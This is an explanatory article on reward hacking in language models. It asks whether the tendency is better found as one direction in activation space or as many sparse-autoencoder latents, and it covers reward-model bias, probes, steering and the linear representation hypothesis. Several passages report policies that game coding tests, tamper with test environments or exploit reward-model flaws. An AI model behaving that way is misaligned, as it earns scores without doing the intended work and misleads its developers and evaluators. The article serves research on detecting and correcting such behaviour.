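# Reward Hacking as a Direction in Activation Space Rather Than as Individual Features

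## Reward models, activations, features and directions

Reward hacking is a failure of AI training in which a system earns a high score through a flaw in its reward, without doing what the designers intended. In language models, it usually involves two networks. A *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score, which is used in place of a person's judgement. A *policy* generates the responses, and training pushes it towards those that score well. If the reward model systematically favours something other than quality, such as length or agreement with the user, researchers call this a bias, and a policy can exploit it. Researchers looking for the source of such behaviour inside these networks can describe what they find as a list of separate features or as a single direction in the space of the network's internal numbers.

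### Training and using a reward model

Training starts from pairs. For each prompt, people or another AI model compare two responses and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected. The developer then takes a language model and replaces the part that predicts the next word with a small component that outputs one number, a design that Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, describe as typical. Training adjusts the network so that chosen responses get higher numbers than rejected ones. The usual rule, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

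P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

Suppose the chosen response scores 3.6 and the rejected one scores 1.2. The gap of 2.4 gives a 92% probability that the chosen response is preferred. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.09. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 8% and the loss would rise to 2.49, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly change it most.

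The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 3.6 means little by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". The comparisons are also flawed, because labellers work under time pressure and with ambiguous instructions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

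*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists several uses for a finished reward model. Developers use it to filter training data. In best-of-N sampling, they have a policy write, say, 16 responses and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The training objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the policy's starting model.

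### How a policy exploits the errors

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. One response confidently answers Sydney, while another correctly answers Canberra but expresses some uncertainty. A reward model that has learned to penalize hedging might still score the first response 3.6 and the second 1.2 (the numbers are invented). A policy trained against that reward model gets higher reward by hedging less, whether or not its answers improve.

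Real reward models penalize hedging, even when it is appropriate. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on questions with known answers, prefixing some responses with an expression of doubt. A sound reward model would rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. All five preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, and their accuracy at picking the right answer fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer was hedged. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared good answers in law and compliance with copies that lacked the appropriate caveats. Of the eight reward models tested, one preferred the good answer in only 21.43% of pairs, and the best did so in 77.14%.

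Reward models' bias against hedging may come from a small lean in the human comparisons used to train them. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) gave a reward model only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's", so that it could score only tone. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human comparisons behind that model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, a small difference that the scores greatly enlarge. Emphatic openings scored lower than plain ones, so the model penalized doubt more than it rewarded confidence. However, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), which had responses state a confidence level, found that every reward model it tested favored high stated confidence, so the bias may have more than one part.

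The general pattern is called Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens. Early in training, a high score and real quality mostly go together. Further optimisation moves the policy towards kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score comes to depend mostly on surface traits.

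### Hackable reward models and hacking policies

A reward model that favours hacked responses and a policy that produces them are different networks with different faults, so evidence about one may not apply to the other. The policy may never produce the responses that the reward model overrates, or the drift penalty may keep it from shifting towards them. Fein and colleagues did not examine whether policies pick up the biases they measured. Zhou and colleagues found that base versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 hedge more than they emphasise, while the versions after RLHF emphasise more than they hedge. This is consistent with policies picking up a reward model's biases, but neither family was trained with the reward model that Zhou and colleagues probed.

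Where researchers have tested this, a reward model's benchmark score has been only loosely related to the quality of policies trained against it. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on a benchmark of good and bad responses, and the scores correlated strongly (0.87) with results in best-of-N sampling. They then trained policies against 17 reward models. Reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, and those built on a different base model from the policy's often gave poor results even when they had scored well. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict and that scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. Policies trained against them both earned steadily rising reward, but one kept improving and the other collapsed.

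Some policies hack their reward without a reward model. For example, a coding policy rewarded by automated tests may learn to game the tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats gaming the tests and tampering with the test environment as separate mechanisms of reward hacking. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and a related model trained by reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. Without a reward model to examine for bias, researchers have to look in the policy, as *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) does for concepts such as shortcut-taking and deception.

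*U-Space* (2026) built a direction from pairs of hacked and genuine responses and used it to tell the two apart in three text-generating models, including for cheating methods that did not appear in the pairs. The models were reading those responses, and a network can represent that a text is a hack without having any tendency to write one.

### Activations and the linear reward head

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, called an *activation*. In a model with 8 billion parameters, each activation typically has about 4,000 coordinates. A reward model usually computes its score from the last token's activation at the last layer, because by then the network has processed the whole response.

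The component that turns this activation into a score, the reward head, is typically a single linear layer. Liu and colleagues write it as

r = w · h

where h is the final activation and w the head's weights. The dot means that one multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. With two coordinates in place of thousands, let w be (0.4, 0.3). If the Sydney answer has the activation (6, 4), it scores 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.6. If the Canberra answer has (3, 0), it scores 1.2.

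Any change in h therefore changes the score by exactly w times that change. Going from the Canberra answer to the Sydney answer adds (3, 4) to the activation, and 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 gives the whole gap of 2.4. This makes the last layer of a reward model an unusually clean place to look for directions, because the score already measures the activation along one of them, w. The same exact relationship isn't guaranteed for earlier layers, because non-linear steps lie between them and the score. A policy outputs text, so it has no single number of this kind to trace back.

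The activation is complex even though the head is linear. The layers below the head come from a general language model, and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) warns that these layers carry many signals unrelated to human preference, which can affect the score.

### Directions, projections and probes

A *direction* is a vector of length 1 in activation space. The *projection* of an activation on a direction is their dot product, a number that measures how far the activation extends in that direction. For example, the projection of the Sydney answer's activation on the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.8, and the Canberra answer's is 1.8.

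*Cosine similarity* measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 for the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. The head w = (0.4, 0.3) has length 0.5, so its similarity to the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.48 / 0.5 = 0.96, and its score rises strongly with movement along that direction. A head of (0.8, −0.6) would have a similarity of 0 and would score both answers at 2.4. In real networks, even small values can matter, because two random vectors with 4,000 coordinates typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. A similarity of 0.2 is therefore a sizeable overlap.

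The simplest way to find a direction is the *difference in means*, which is the average activation over examples with some property minus the average over examples without it, scaled to length 1. The two invented pairs below each contain a confident wrong answer and a hedged right answer.

| Response | Activation | Reward | Projection on (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, wrong (Sydney) | (6, 4) | 3.6 | 6.8 |
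| Confident, wrong (second question) | (4, 6) | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Hedged, right (Canberra) | (3, 0) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Hedged, right (second question) | (1, 2) | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The wrong answers average (5, 5) and the right ones (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8).

Subtraction removes what the two groups share and keeps all their average differences. The groups in the table differ in both tone and truth, so the direction mixes the two. Fein and colleagues avoid this by using pairs with the same question and answer that differ only in the hedge. The examples determine what a direction can mean, so a label such as "hacking direction" is accurate only to the extent that the pairs isolate hacking from other differences.

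A *linear probe* is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of activation coordinates. With weights (1, 1) and a constant of −6, the Sydney answer scores 6 + 4 − 6 = 4 and the Canberra answer scores −3. The probe predicts "hacked" when the score is above zero. Researchers commonly fit the weights by logistic regression to separate the two groups as well as possible. The weights also define a direction, which can differ from the difference in means. Marks and Tegmark explain in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that if an unrelated feature's direction is not perpendicular to that of the feature of interest, logistic regression adjusts the weights to cancel the interference. The resulting direction may separate the examples well but differ from the one along which the network represents the feature.

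They tested the difference on true and false statements by *steering*, which means changing activations along a direction while the model runs. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. With directions built from statements about cities, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 in LLaMA-2-13B and the difference in means scored 0.77, though the two kinds of probe classified the test statements about equally well. Difference in means does not always steer better. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that logistic regression detected best and difference in means steered best for deception and for awareness of high stakes, but the pattern reversed for sycophancy, which is deference to a user's mistaken belief.

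Researchers often grade a probe or a direction by its *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. If three hacked responses have projections of 7.2, 6.8 and 2.0, and two good ones have projections of 2.2 and 1.8, the hacked response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores and needs no cut-off. It also doesn't reflect how rare the positives are, so where hacks are scarce, a detector with an AUC of 0.9 can still raise mostly false alarms.

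### A list of latents or one direction

A *feature* is a property of the input or the behaviour that the network represents, such as hedging or the presence of code. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network meant to break activations down into features. It has many more units, called *latents*, than the activation has coordinates, and it is trained to rebuild each activation from a few latents while the rest stay at zero. Each latent has a direction, and the rebuilt activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how active its latent is, plus a constant vector.

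Suppose a two-dimensional SAE has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Ignoring the constant, the vector (3, 4) can be written as 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third alone. The pressure for sparseness favours the latter because it uses fewer latents. Real SAEs are larger, and the one that Zhang and colleagues built into a reward model has 16 times as many latents as the activation has coordinates. They had GPT-4o describe the latents from texts that activate them, and it described one as "calculations and programming". Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one feature a person can name, but training does not guarantee this.

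In the example, the step from the good answers to the hacked ones was (3, 4). If the SAE had only the first two latents, say one for an assertive tone and one for missing caveats, the hacking tendency would appear as a rise of 3 in the first and 4 in the second. As a direction, it is a single movement of length 5. The choice between these descriptions matters little in two dimensions. In a real network, however, the shift may be spread over hundreds of related latents, none of which changes much, and an investigator who checks latents one at a time could miss it. A direction would add up the small changes, but it would also hide what they consist of, and it might group tendencies that occur separately in other settings. Whether a hacking tendency should be described by a list of latents or by one direction depends on four narrower questions, each of which experiments can address.

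- Can the direction be read? Its projection should separate hacked from good responses, including kinds of hack that had no part in finding it.
- Does acting on it change behaviour? Researchers can steer along the direction, or remove it from the activations, and see whether the reward model's scores or the policy's conduct shift as predicted. A direction may separate examples well and fail here.
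- Is one direction enough? *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of reasoning and memorisation, compares a single direction with a probe that is free to use all 1,024 coordinates. If the direction does as well, one dimension describes the difference, at least for that model and that data. If it falls short, the tendency may need a *subspace*, the set of all combinations of several directions.
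- Does it spare what the developer wants to keep? A reward model that ignored agreement altogether would no longer favour agreeing with a false claim, but it would also stop giving credit for agreeing with a user who is right.

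## What the linear representation hypothesis claims

The search for a hacking direction relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that neural networks represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. In 2013, researchers noticed that the step from the vector for "king" to the vector for "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", suggesting that a single direction represented the change from male to female words. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2025, up from two in 2022. Many papers simply assume the hypothesis to justify probes, sparse autoencoders or steering.

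### Subspace, measurement and intervention

Researchers mean at least three things by the linear representation hypothesis, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) defined formally and related to one another in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. In the *subspace* sense, examples that differ only in the concept have representations that always differ along the same line. In the *measurement* sense, a linear probe can read the concept. In the *intervention* sense, adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

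Their setting is the last step of a language model, where it chooses the next word. The final activation h represents the text so far, and each word y in the vocabulary has its own vector u(y). The probability of a word depends on the dot product of the two:

P(y) ∝ e^(h · u(y))

A concept, in their sense, is anything that can vary while the rest stays fixed, such as whether a word is male or female. It has a direction in the subspace sense if u(queen) − u(king), u(woman) − u(man) and all similar differences point the same way, along some vector r. Measurement then follows in one line, because everything that the two words share cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

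log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king)) = α (h · r)

Here α is a positive number that depends on the pair of words. So we can use the same vector r to read the concept for every pair, whether the text is about monarchs or neighbours.

To change a concept, one adds a second vector, s, to h. To make female words more likely, s must have a positive dot product with r. To avoid changing an independent concept, such as whether the text is in English or French, s must also be at right angles to that concept's reading vector. Suppose the reading vectors are (1, 0) for gender and (0.6, 0.8) for language. Adding (1, 0) would change the gender but also push the text towards French. Adding (0.8, −0.6) would change the gender without affecting the language. Reading a concept and changing it therefore require different vectors, unless the reading vectors of all the independent concepts are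 already at right angles.

Park and colleagues reconcile the two by redefining the right angle. Training fixes only the probabilities of words, so someone could stretch or skew all the word vectors, compensate in the activations, and leave every probability unchanged. Ordinary angles between word vectors therefore have no guaranteed meaning. The *causal inner product* replaces the dot product with one that puts any two concepts that can vary independently at right angles. Under it, a concept's reading vector and steering vector coincide. Park and colleagues estimate it from the covariance matrix of the vocabulary, Cov(u), which records how much each coordinate varies from word to word and how each pair of coordinates varies together. In ordinary coordinates, the steering vector s is related to the reading vector r by s = Cov(u)⁻¹ r.

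They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, including verb endings, plurals and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts, which seemed to have no common direction. The French–Spanish direction, built from single words, separated French from Spanish passages of Wikipedia, while the male–female direction could not. When they added the gender vector to the model's representation of "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word.

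The right angles are weaker evidence than they seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) found that they occur "practically everywhere, even at places they should not". This is expected, because even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space.

A larger problem for the study of reward hacking is that the formalism needs pairs of single words. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that "The earth is flat" is false although no single word in it makes it so. Similarly, no single word makes a response a reward hack. Nguyen and Leng instead take the differences between activations on contrasting prompts, scale them to a common length, and average them. This method is close to the difference in means, but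 it lacks the proof that the word-pair formalism had.

The theorems also cover only the final layer of a model that predicts words. A reward model has a reward head in place of the word vectors, so the theorems do not apply to it directly. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* gives a theoretical reason to expect some linear structure in the network beneath the head, based on the next-word objective and the way gradient descent finds solutions. But as Lee and colleagues note, such theory concerns the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why.

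### Why the best reader can be a poor lever

In practice, researchers rarely have the causal inner product. They have two sets of activations and must choose a direction, and the best choice depends on what they want to do with it. Suppose that the first coordinate of an activation rises by 2 when a response is hacked, but also rises with the length of the response. The second coordinate records length alone. Hacked and good responses are equally long on average, so the difference in means is d = (2, 0). If length has a variance of 1 and other noise adds another 1 to the first coordinate, the covariance matrix within each group is

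Σ = [2 1; 1 1]

with the rows separated by a semicolon. The two coordinates are correlated because both respond to length. A good reader would exploit this by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the length and leaves the hacking signal with less noise. The standard formula for the direction that best separates two groups with the same covariance, Fisher's discriminant, does exactly that. It gives Σ⁻¹d = (2, −2).

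| Direction | Gap between group averages | Standard deviation within a group | AUC | What a step of length 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.84 | (2, 0) |
| Best reader, (0.71, −0.71) | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.92 | (1.41, −1.41) |

The AUCs assume that each group has a bell-shaped distribution. The second direction separates hacked from good responses better, but a step along it also lowers the length coordinate, in which the two groups do not differ. The steered activation therefore resembles that of an unusually short hacked response. The difference in means separates the groups less well, but adding it turns an average good response into an average hacked one. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the second direction a "filter" and the difference in means a "pattern", and recommends the pattern for specifying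 a concept.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this split in three real models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They tried a whole range of directions,

w ∝ (Σ + kI)⁻¹ d

where I is the identity matrix. When k is small, the formula corrects strongly for covariance. As k grows, the correction fades and w turns towards the difference in means. A direction could look like a good lever merely because it disturbs the model more, so they compared all directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For both truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked best closer to the difference in means than reading did, and this held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The difference in means was not always the best lever, however. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56%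 more strongly, though the advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matching texts for reading and steering.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) confines a probe to the subspace in which changes affect the output most. This improved steering substantially and lowered median detection accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes seem to gain a little accuracy from directions that the model hardly uses. A high AUC for a hacking probe is therefore poor evidence that steering along the probe's weights would change the model's hacking.

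### A family of hypotheses

The vectors for reading and for changing also differ in a more basic way: they change differently when a coordinate is rescaled. Suppose someone doubled the first coordinate of every activation in the example and adjusted the next layer to keep the network's outputs exactly the same. The difference in means would go from (2, 0) to (4, 0), but the probe (1, −1) would have to become (0.5, −1) to give the same readings. The cosine similarity between them would drop from 0.71 to 0.45.

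*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which changes of coordinates they treat as only changes of description. Claims about how many dimensions a concept needs still make sense if any reversible stretching, skewing and shifting counts as a change of description, because none of these turns a line into a plane. Claims about cosines make sense only if the allowed changes are limited to shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. Claims about lengths, such as how far to push an activation, require excluding uniform scaling as well.

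Researchers often switch between these claims without noticing. Yao and colleagues' main example is a well-known study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who used one difference in means in two ways. They added it to activations, where its length matters, and they removed the activations' component along it, where only its direction matters. Both interventions worked, and they presented both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both results but argue that they concern different mathematical objects, so one does not automatically support the other.

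A developer has one trained network with one set of coordinates, so its cosines are facts about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say that anyone who claims more should show that the cosines are stable across training runs, which researchers seldom do. For reward hacking, this makes "one direction is enough" a more robust kind of claim than "the hacking direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the sycophancy direction", because the second needs a reason to trust the geometry in which someone measured the cosine.

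### Some features or all of them

The hypothesis also has a weak version, in which networks represent some features as directions, and a strong version, in which they represent all features that way. Lee and colleagues trace this distinction to a 2024 essay by Smith.

The strong version is false if a direction means a single line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle and the months of the year in another, and a circle needs two dimensions. If seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1 and projected onto the line through its centre and Monday, Monday lands at 1, but Tuesday and Sunday both land at 0.62, and Thursday and Friday both land at −0.90. No single line through the centre can keep all seven days apart in their proper order. Steering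 by adding a fixed vector fails too, because "three days later" is a rotation around the circle, and the step it requires depends on the starting day. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to work out which day comes a given number of days after another.

Other studies covered in Lee and colleagues' survey found that models represent numbers in addition problems as spirals, and that an older kind of network represents a token's position as concentric shells. Some researchers keep the term "linear" by allowing a feature to occupy a subspace of several dimensions. The circle then counts as linear, but a single direction is no longer guaranteed to be enough to represent a feature.

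A *feature manifold* is a feature whose values form a curve or a surface. It can mislead someone who reads a list of SAE latents, because an SAE can split it across many of them. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on points around a circle. SAEs with more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs, one per latent, which slightly lowered the training loss. In a simulation with one very common manifold and many simple features, an SAE with 100 million latents found only about 3 million features, because most of the latents went to the manifold. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real networks. When they let the points vary in their distance from the centre, as real activations may, the SAEs stopped subdividing early. Still, if many related latents shift slightly when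 a model hacks, they may be pieces of one curved feature or separate features that tend to occur together.

Nobody can refute the weak version, by contrast, because any counterexample can be dismissed as not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose that each claim should name a model, a layer, a feature and a set of data. Their best example is a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time, which looked like evidence against linear representation. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were right 99% of the time. Only the definition of the feature had changed. A failure to find a direction for "hacking" could likewise mean that the network represents a related property instead, such as whether a response would satisfy a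 hurried grader.

They also want researchers to state whether each claim is that the network forms a representation, which a probe can test, or that its later layers use that representation, which only an intervention can test.

### When a difference in means steers reliably

Even where a direction exists, steering along it works much better for some behaviours than for others. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built difference-in-means vectors for 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and used them to steer Llama-2-7B-Chat. On average, the vectors shifted answers as intended, but about a third of individual answers moved the opposite way, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

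Two properties of the activations predicted which datasets would steer well. One was agreement among the examples. Each pair of contrasting answers gives a difference vector, and the steering vector is the average of these. If two pairs give (3, 4) and (3, −4), each difference has length 5, but the average is (3, 0), with length 3, because the opposing components cancel. In Braun's most steerable datasets, the individual differences were typically about twice as long as their average, compared with more than four times as long in the least steerable, where most of each difference cancelled out.

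The other predictor was how well the two groups separated along the difference-in-means line, measured by the gap between their averages divided by their typical standard deviation. In a poorly steerable dataset that Braun plots, the groups overlapped along this line but separated completely along Fisher's discriminant, so a researcher who looked only at the discriminant would have expected steering to work.

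Braun tried seven styles of prompt, with and without instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour had cosines as low as 0.07 but steered about equally well, and datasets that were hard to steer with one style tended to be hard to steer with the others. Braun takes this to mean that reliability depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour. The result also suggests some caution about calling any such vector *the* direction for a behaviour, since a nearly perpendicular one may steer about as well.

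Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the result to six models from three families and 38 datasets covering personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = (length of the difference in means)² / (total variance of both groups)

In the two-coordinate example above, the ratio is 4 / (3 + 3) = 0.67. Across the models and datasets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly steering moved the answers, and 0.74 after controlling for the dataset or the layer. Agreement among the examples correlated with steering strength nearly as well.

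To find out why, they made artificial activations from a known true direction plus a random mixture of other features. The ratio correlated strongly (0.91) with how closely the difference in means matched the true direction. It correlated only weakly with the number of other features active at once (−0.33), and not at all with how much the features' directions overlapped. This supports the explanation that steering works when averaging the examples recovers the right direction. However, the artificial activations were built with a true direction, so the test can't show what happens when a behaviour has none.

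These are correlations, and both studies scored steering by its effect on multiple-choice answers. A policy that games its tests does so over many lines of code, where steering that works on a single answer may fail or degrade the code. The two predictors are still useful because anyone with pairs of hacked and good responses can easily compute them before steering. A low value is a sign that the average may not represent a common tendency.

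### What a hacking direction needs from the hypothesis

A hacking direction can exist even if the strong version of the hypothesis is false. For example, a network can arrange the days of the week in a circle while its hacked and good responses differ along a line. Detecting hacking only requires that, in one model, at one layer and on a stated set of responses, the projection on some direction separates the two groups. Changing hacking also requires that the network use that direction to produce its score or text. Both requirements are local and need only the weak version, so success with one hack in one model is only modest evidence that the same will hold for another hack or model.

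The hypothesis also doesn't guarantee that any particular behaviour has a direction. LLaMA-2 apparently had none for the relation of things to their parts, and the directions for some of Braun's datasets had barely any effect. A behaviour can lack a single direction even in the last layer of a reward model, where the score is exactly linear in the activation. Suppose the reward head is w = (0.4, 0.3), and a confident tone shifts the activation by (3, 0) on medical questions and by (0, 4) on legal ones. Either shift adds 1.2 to the score, so a benchmark would show a uniform bias towards confidence, but the two shifts are at right angles. Their average points along (0.6, 0.8), and removing the component in that direction from every activation would cut the bias on medical questions to 0.34 and turn the bias on legal questions into a penalty of 0.34.

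## Why a behaviour spread over correlated features may be better described by a direction

Hacked responses may differ from good ones only by small shifts in dozens of related features, such as a more assertive tone, greater length and fewer caveats. A direction can combine these shifts into a larger one, which may be easier to detect than any of them alone.

### The average shift is a direction

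The argument starts from a common version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which an activation is approximately a sum of feature vectors. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define it in essentially this way:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_N d_N

Here d₁ is the vector for the first feature and f₁ measures how strongly that feature is present. The feature vectors are the same in hacked and good responses, so the difference in means, before scaling to length 1, depends only on how the strengths change:

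Δ = δ₁d₁ + δ₂d₂ + … + δ_N d_N

where δ₁ is the change in the first feature's average strength. This Δ is a single vector however many features contribute to it, and features that don't change on average drop out.

In a reward model, Δ also fixes the average advantage that hacked responses enjoy. Because the reward head is linear, the gap between the two groups' average scores is

w · Δ = δ₁(w · d₁) + δ₂(w · d₂) + … + δ_N(w · d_N)

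Suppose 50 features each rise by 0.2 in hacked responses, and a rise of 1 in any of them adds 0.05 to the score. Hacked responses then score half a point higher, but each feature contributes only 0.01 of that. Removing any one feature would shrink the gap by 2%, so an investigator who tested them one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered.

### Adding up fifty weak signals

The same arithmetic applies to detection. Suppose that 50 latents are each 0.2 standard deviations higher, on average, in hacked responses. If the distributions are bell-shaped, a gap of g standard deviations between two groups gives

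AUC = Φ(g / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. One latent alone has an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing.

Summing the 50 latents increases the gap between the groups to 50 × 0.2 = 10. If the latents' noise is independent, much of it cancels, and the standard deviation of the sum is only √50, about 7.1. The gap is then 1.41 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of 0.84. With 200 such latents, the AUC would be 0.98.

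This result depends heavily on the latents being independent. Suppose instead that, within each group, every pair of latents has a correlation of 0.1. Each of the 50 × 49 ordered pairs then adds 0.1 to the variance of the sum, which rises from 50 to 295, and the standard deviation rises to 17.2. The gap falls to 0.58 standard deviations and the AUC to 0.66. Adding more latents of the same kind hardly helps, because the AUC would only reach 0.67 even with an unlimited number of them.

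### Correlation caused by hacking or by something else

So it matters why the latents are correlated. A model with one shared factor makes this clear. Let the activity of latent i be

xᵢ = δH + cz + eᵢ

H is 1 for a hacked response and 0 for a good one. The shared factor z is something else that varies within both groups, such as the length of the response, and has mean 0 and variance 1. The last term is the latent's own noise, with variance 1 − c². Within a group, any two latents then have a correlation of c². The sum of n latents is

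nδH + ncz + (e₁ + … + eₙ)

When n latents are summed, the contributions of hacking and length both grow in proportion to n, while the independent noise grows only as √n. Summing more latents therefore reduces the noise relative to the hacking signal, but not the effect of length.

Both hacking and length make the latents rise and fall together, so either could produce an average correlation of about 0.1 in an equal mix of hacked and good responses. If hacking produced all of it, hacking must shift each latent by 0.67 standard deviations, and the sum of 50 latents would separate the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999. If length produced nearly all of it and hacking shifts each latent by only 0.2 standard deviations, the AUC is 0.66. Measuring the correlation among good responses alone helps to tell these cases apart, because hacking cannot produce any correlation there.

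The damage also depends on how length affects the latents:

| What is measured | Gap between groups | Standard deviation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | 0.2 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Sum of 50, independent noise | 10 | 7.1 | 0.84 |
| Sum of 50, length raises them all | 10 | 17.2 | 0.66 |
| Sum of 50, length raises half and lowers half | 10 | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Sum of 50, minus 50 others that track only length | 10 | 9.5 | 0.77 |

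In the last row, subtracting latents that track length recovers much of the performance lost to length. The result is still a direction, since it is a weighted sum, but it is no longer the difference in means. It detects the behaviour well but may work poorly for steering the model.

Real features presumably share many causes. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a set of artificial activations for testing SAEs, uses a larger version of the model above, with 16,384 features and 25 shared factors.

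Features that occur together may also share part of their direction. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress and then rebuild lists recording which of 10,000 words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia. When the compression was tight, or when training penalised large weights, related words received overlapping vectors, so the presence of "December" helped the network rebuild "Christmas". Such overlap would make a shift spread over many features larger. If 50 features with vectors of length 1 each rise by 0.2, Δ has length 1.4 when the vectors are perpendicular and 4.6 when every pair has a cosine of 0.2. But shared noise grows in the same way, so a longer Δ isn't necessarily easier to detect. The overlap also reflects only which features occur together in the training text, whatever the reason.

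### Why latents make unstable units

Several findings suggest that latents are not fixed, complete pieces of the network. If they were, a list of latents would still be a better description than a direction.

A larger SAE may divide a feature among several latents, which researchers call *splitting*. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with one latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Splitting can make a small shift even smaller in each latent. Suppose a latent is active in 4% of good responses and 8% of hacked ones, a shift of 0.17 standard deviations. If it splits into four latents, each active in 1% of good responses and 2% of hacked ones, each shifts by only 0.08 standard deviations.

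A single latent can also combine several features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could represent them with six latents and activate two at a time, but a larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", and activate only one. They trained a second SAE on the latents' directions and found that an "Einstein" latent broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so large SAEs contain latents that are not basic units. They also moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found that some carried information the smaller SAE had missed altogether, which shows that small SAEs are incomplete.

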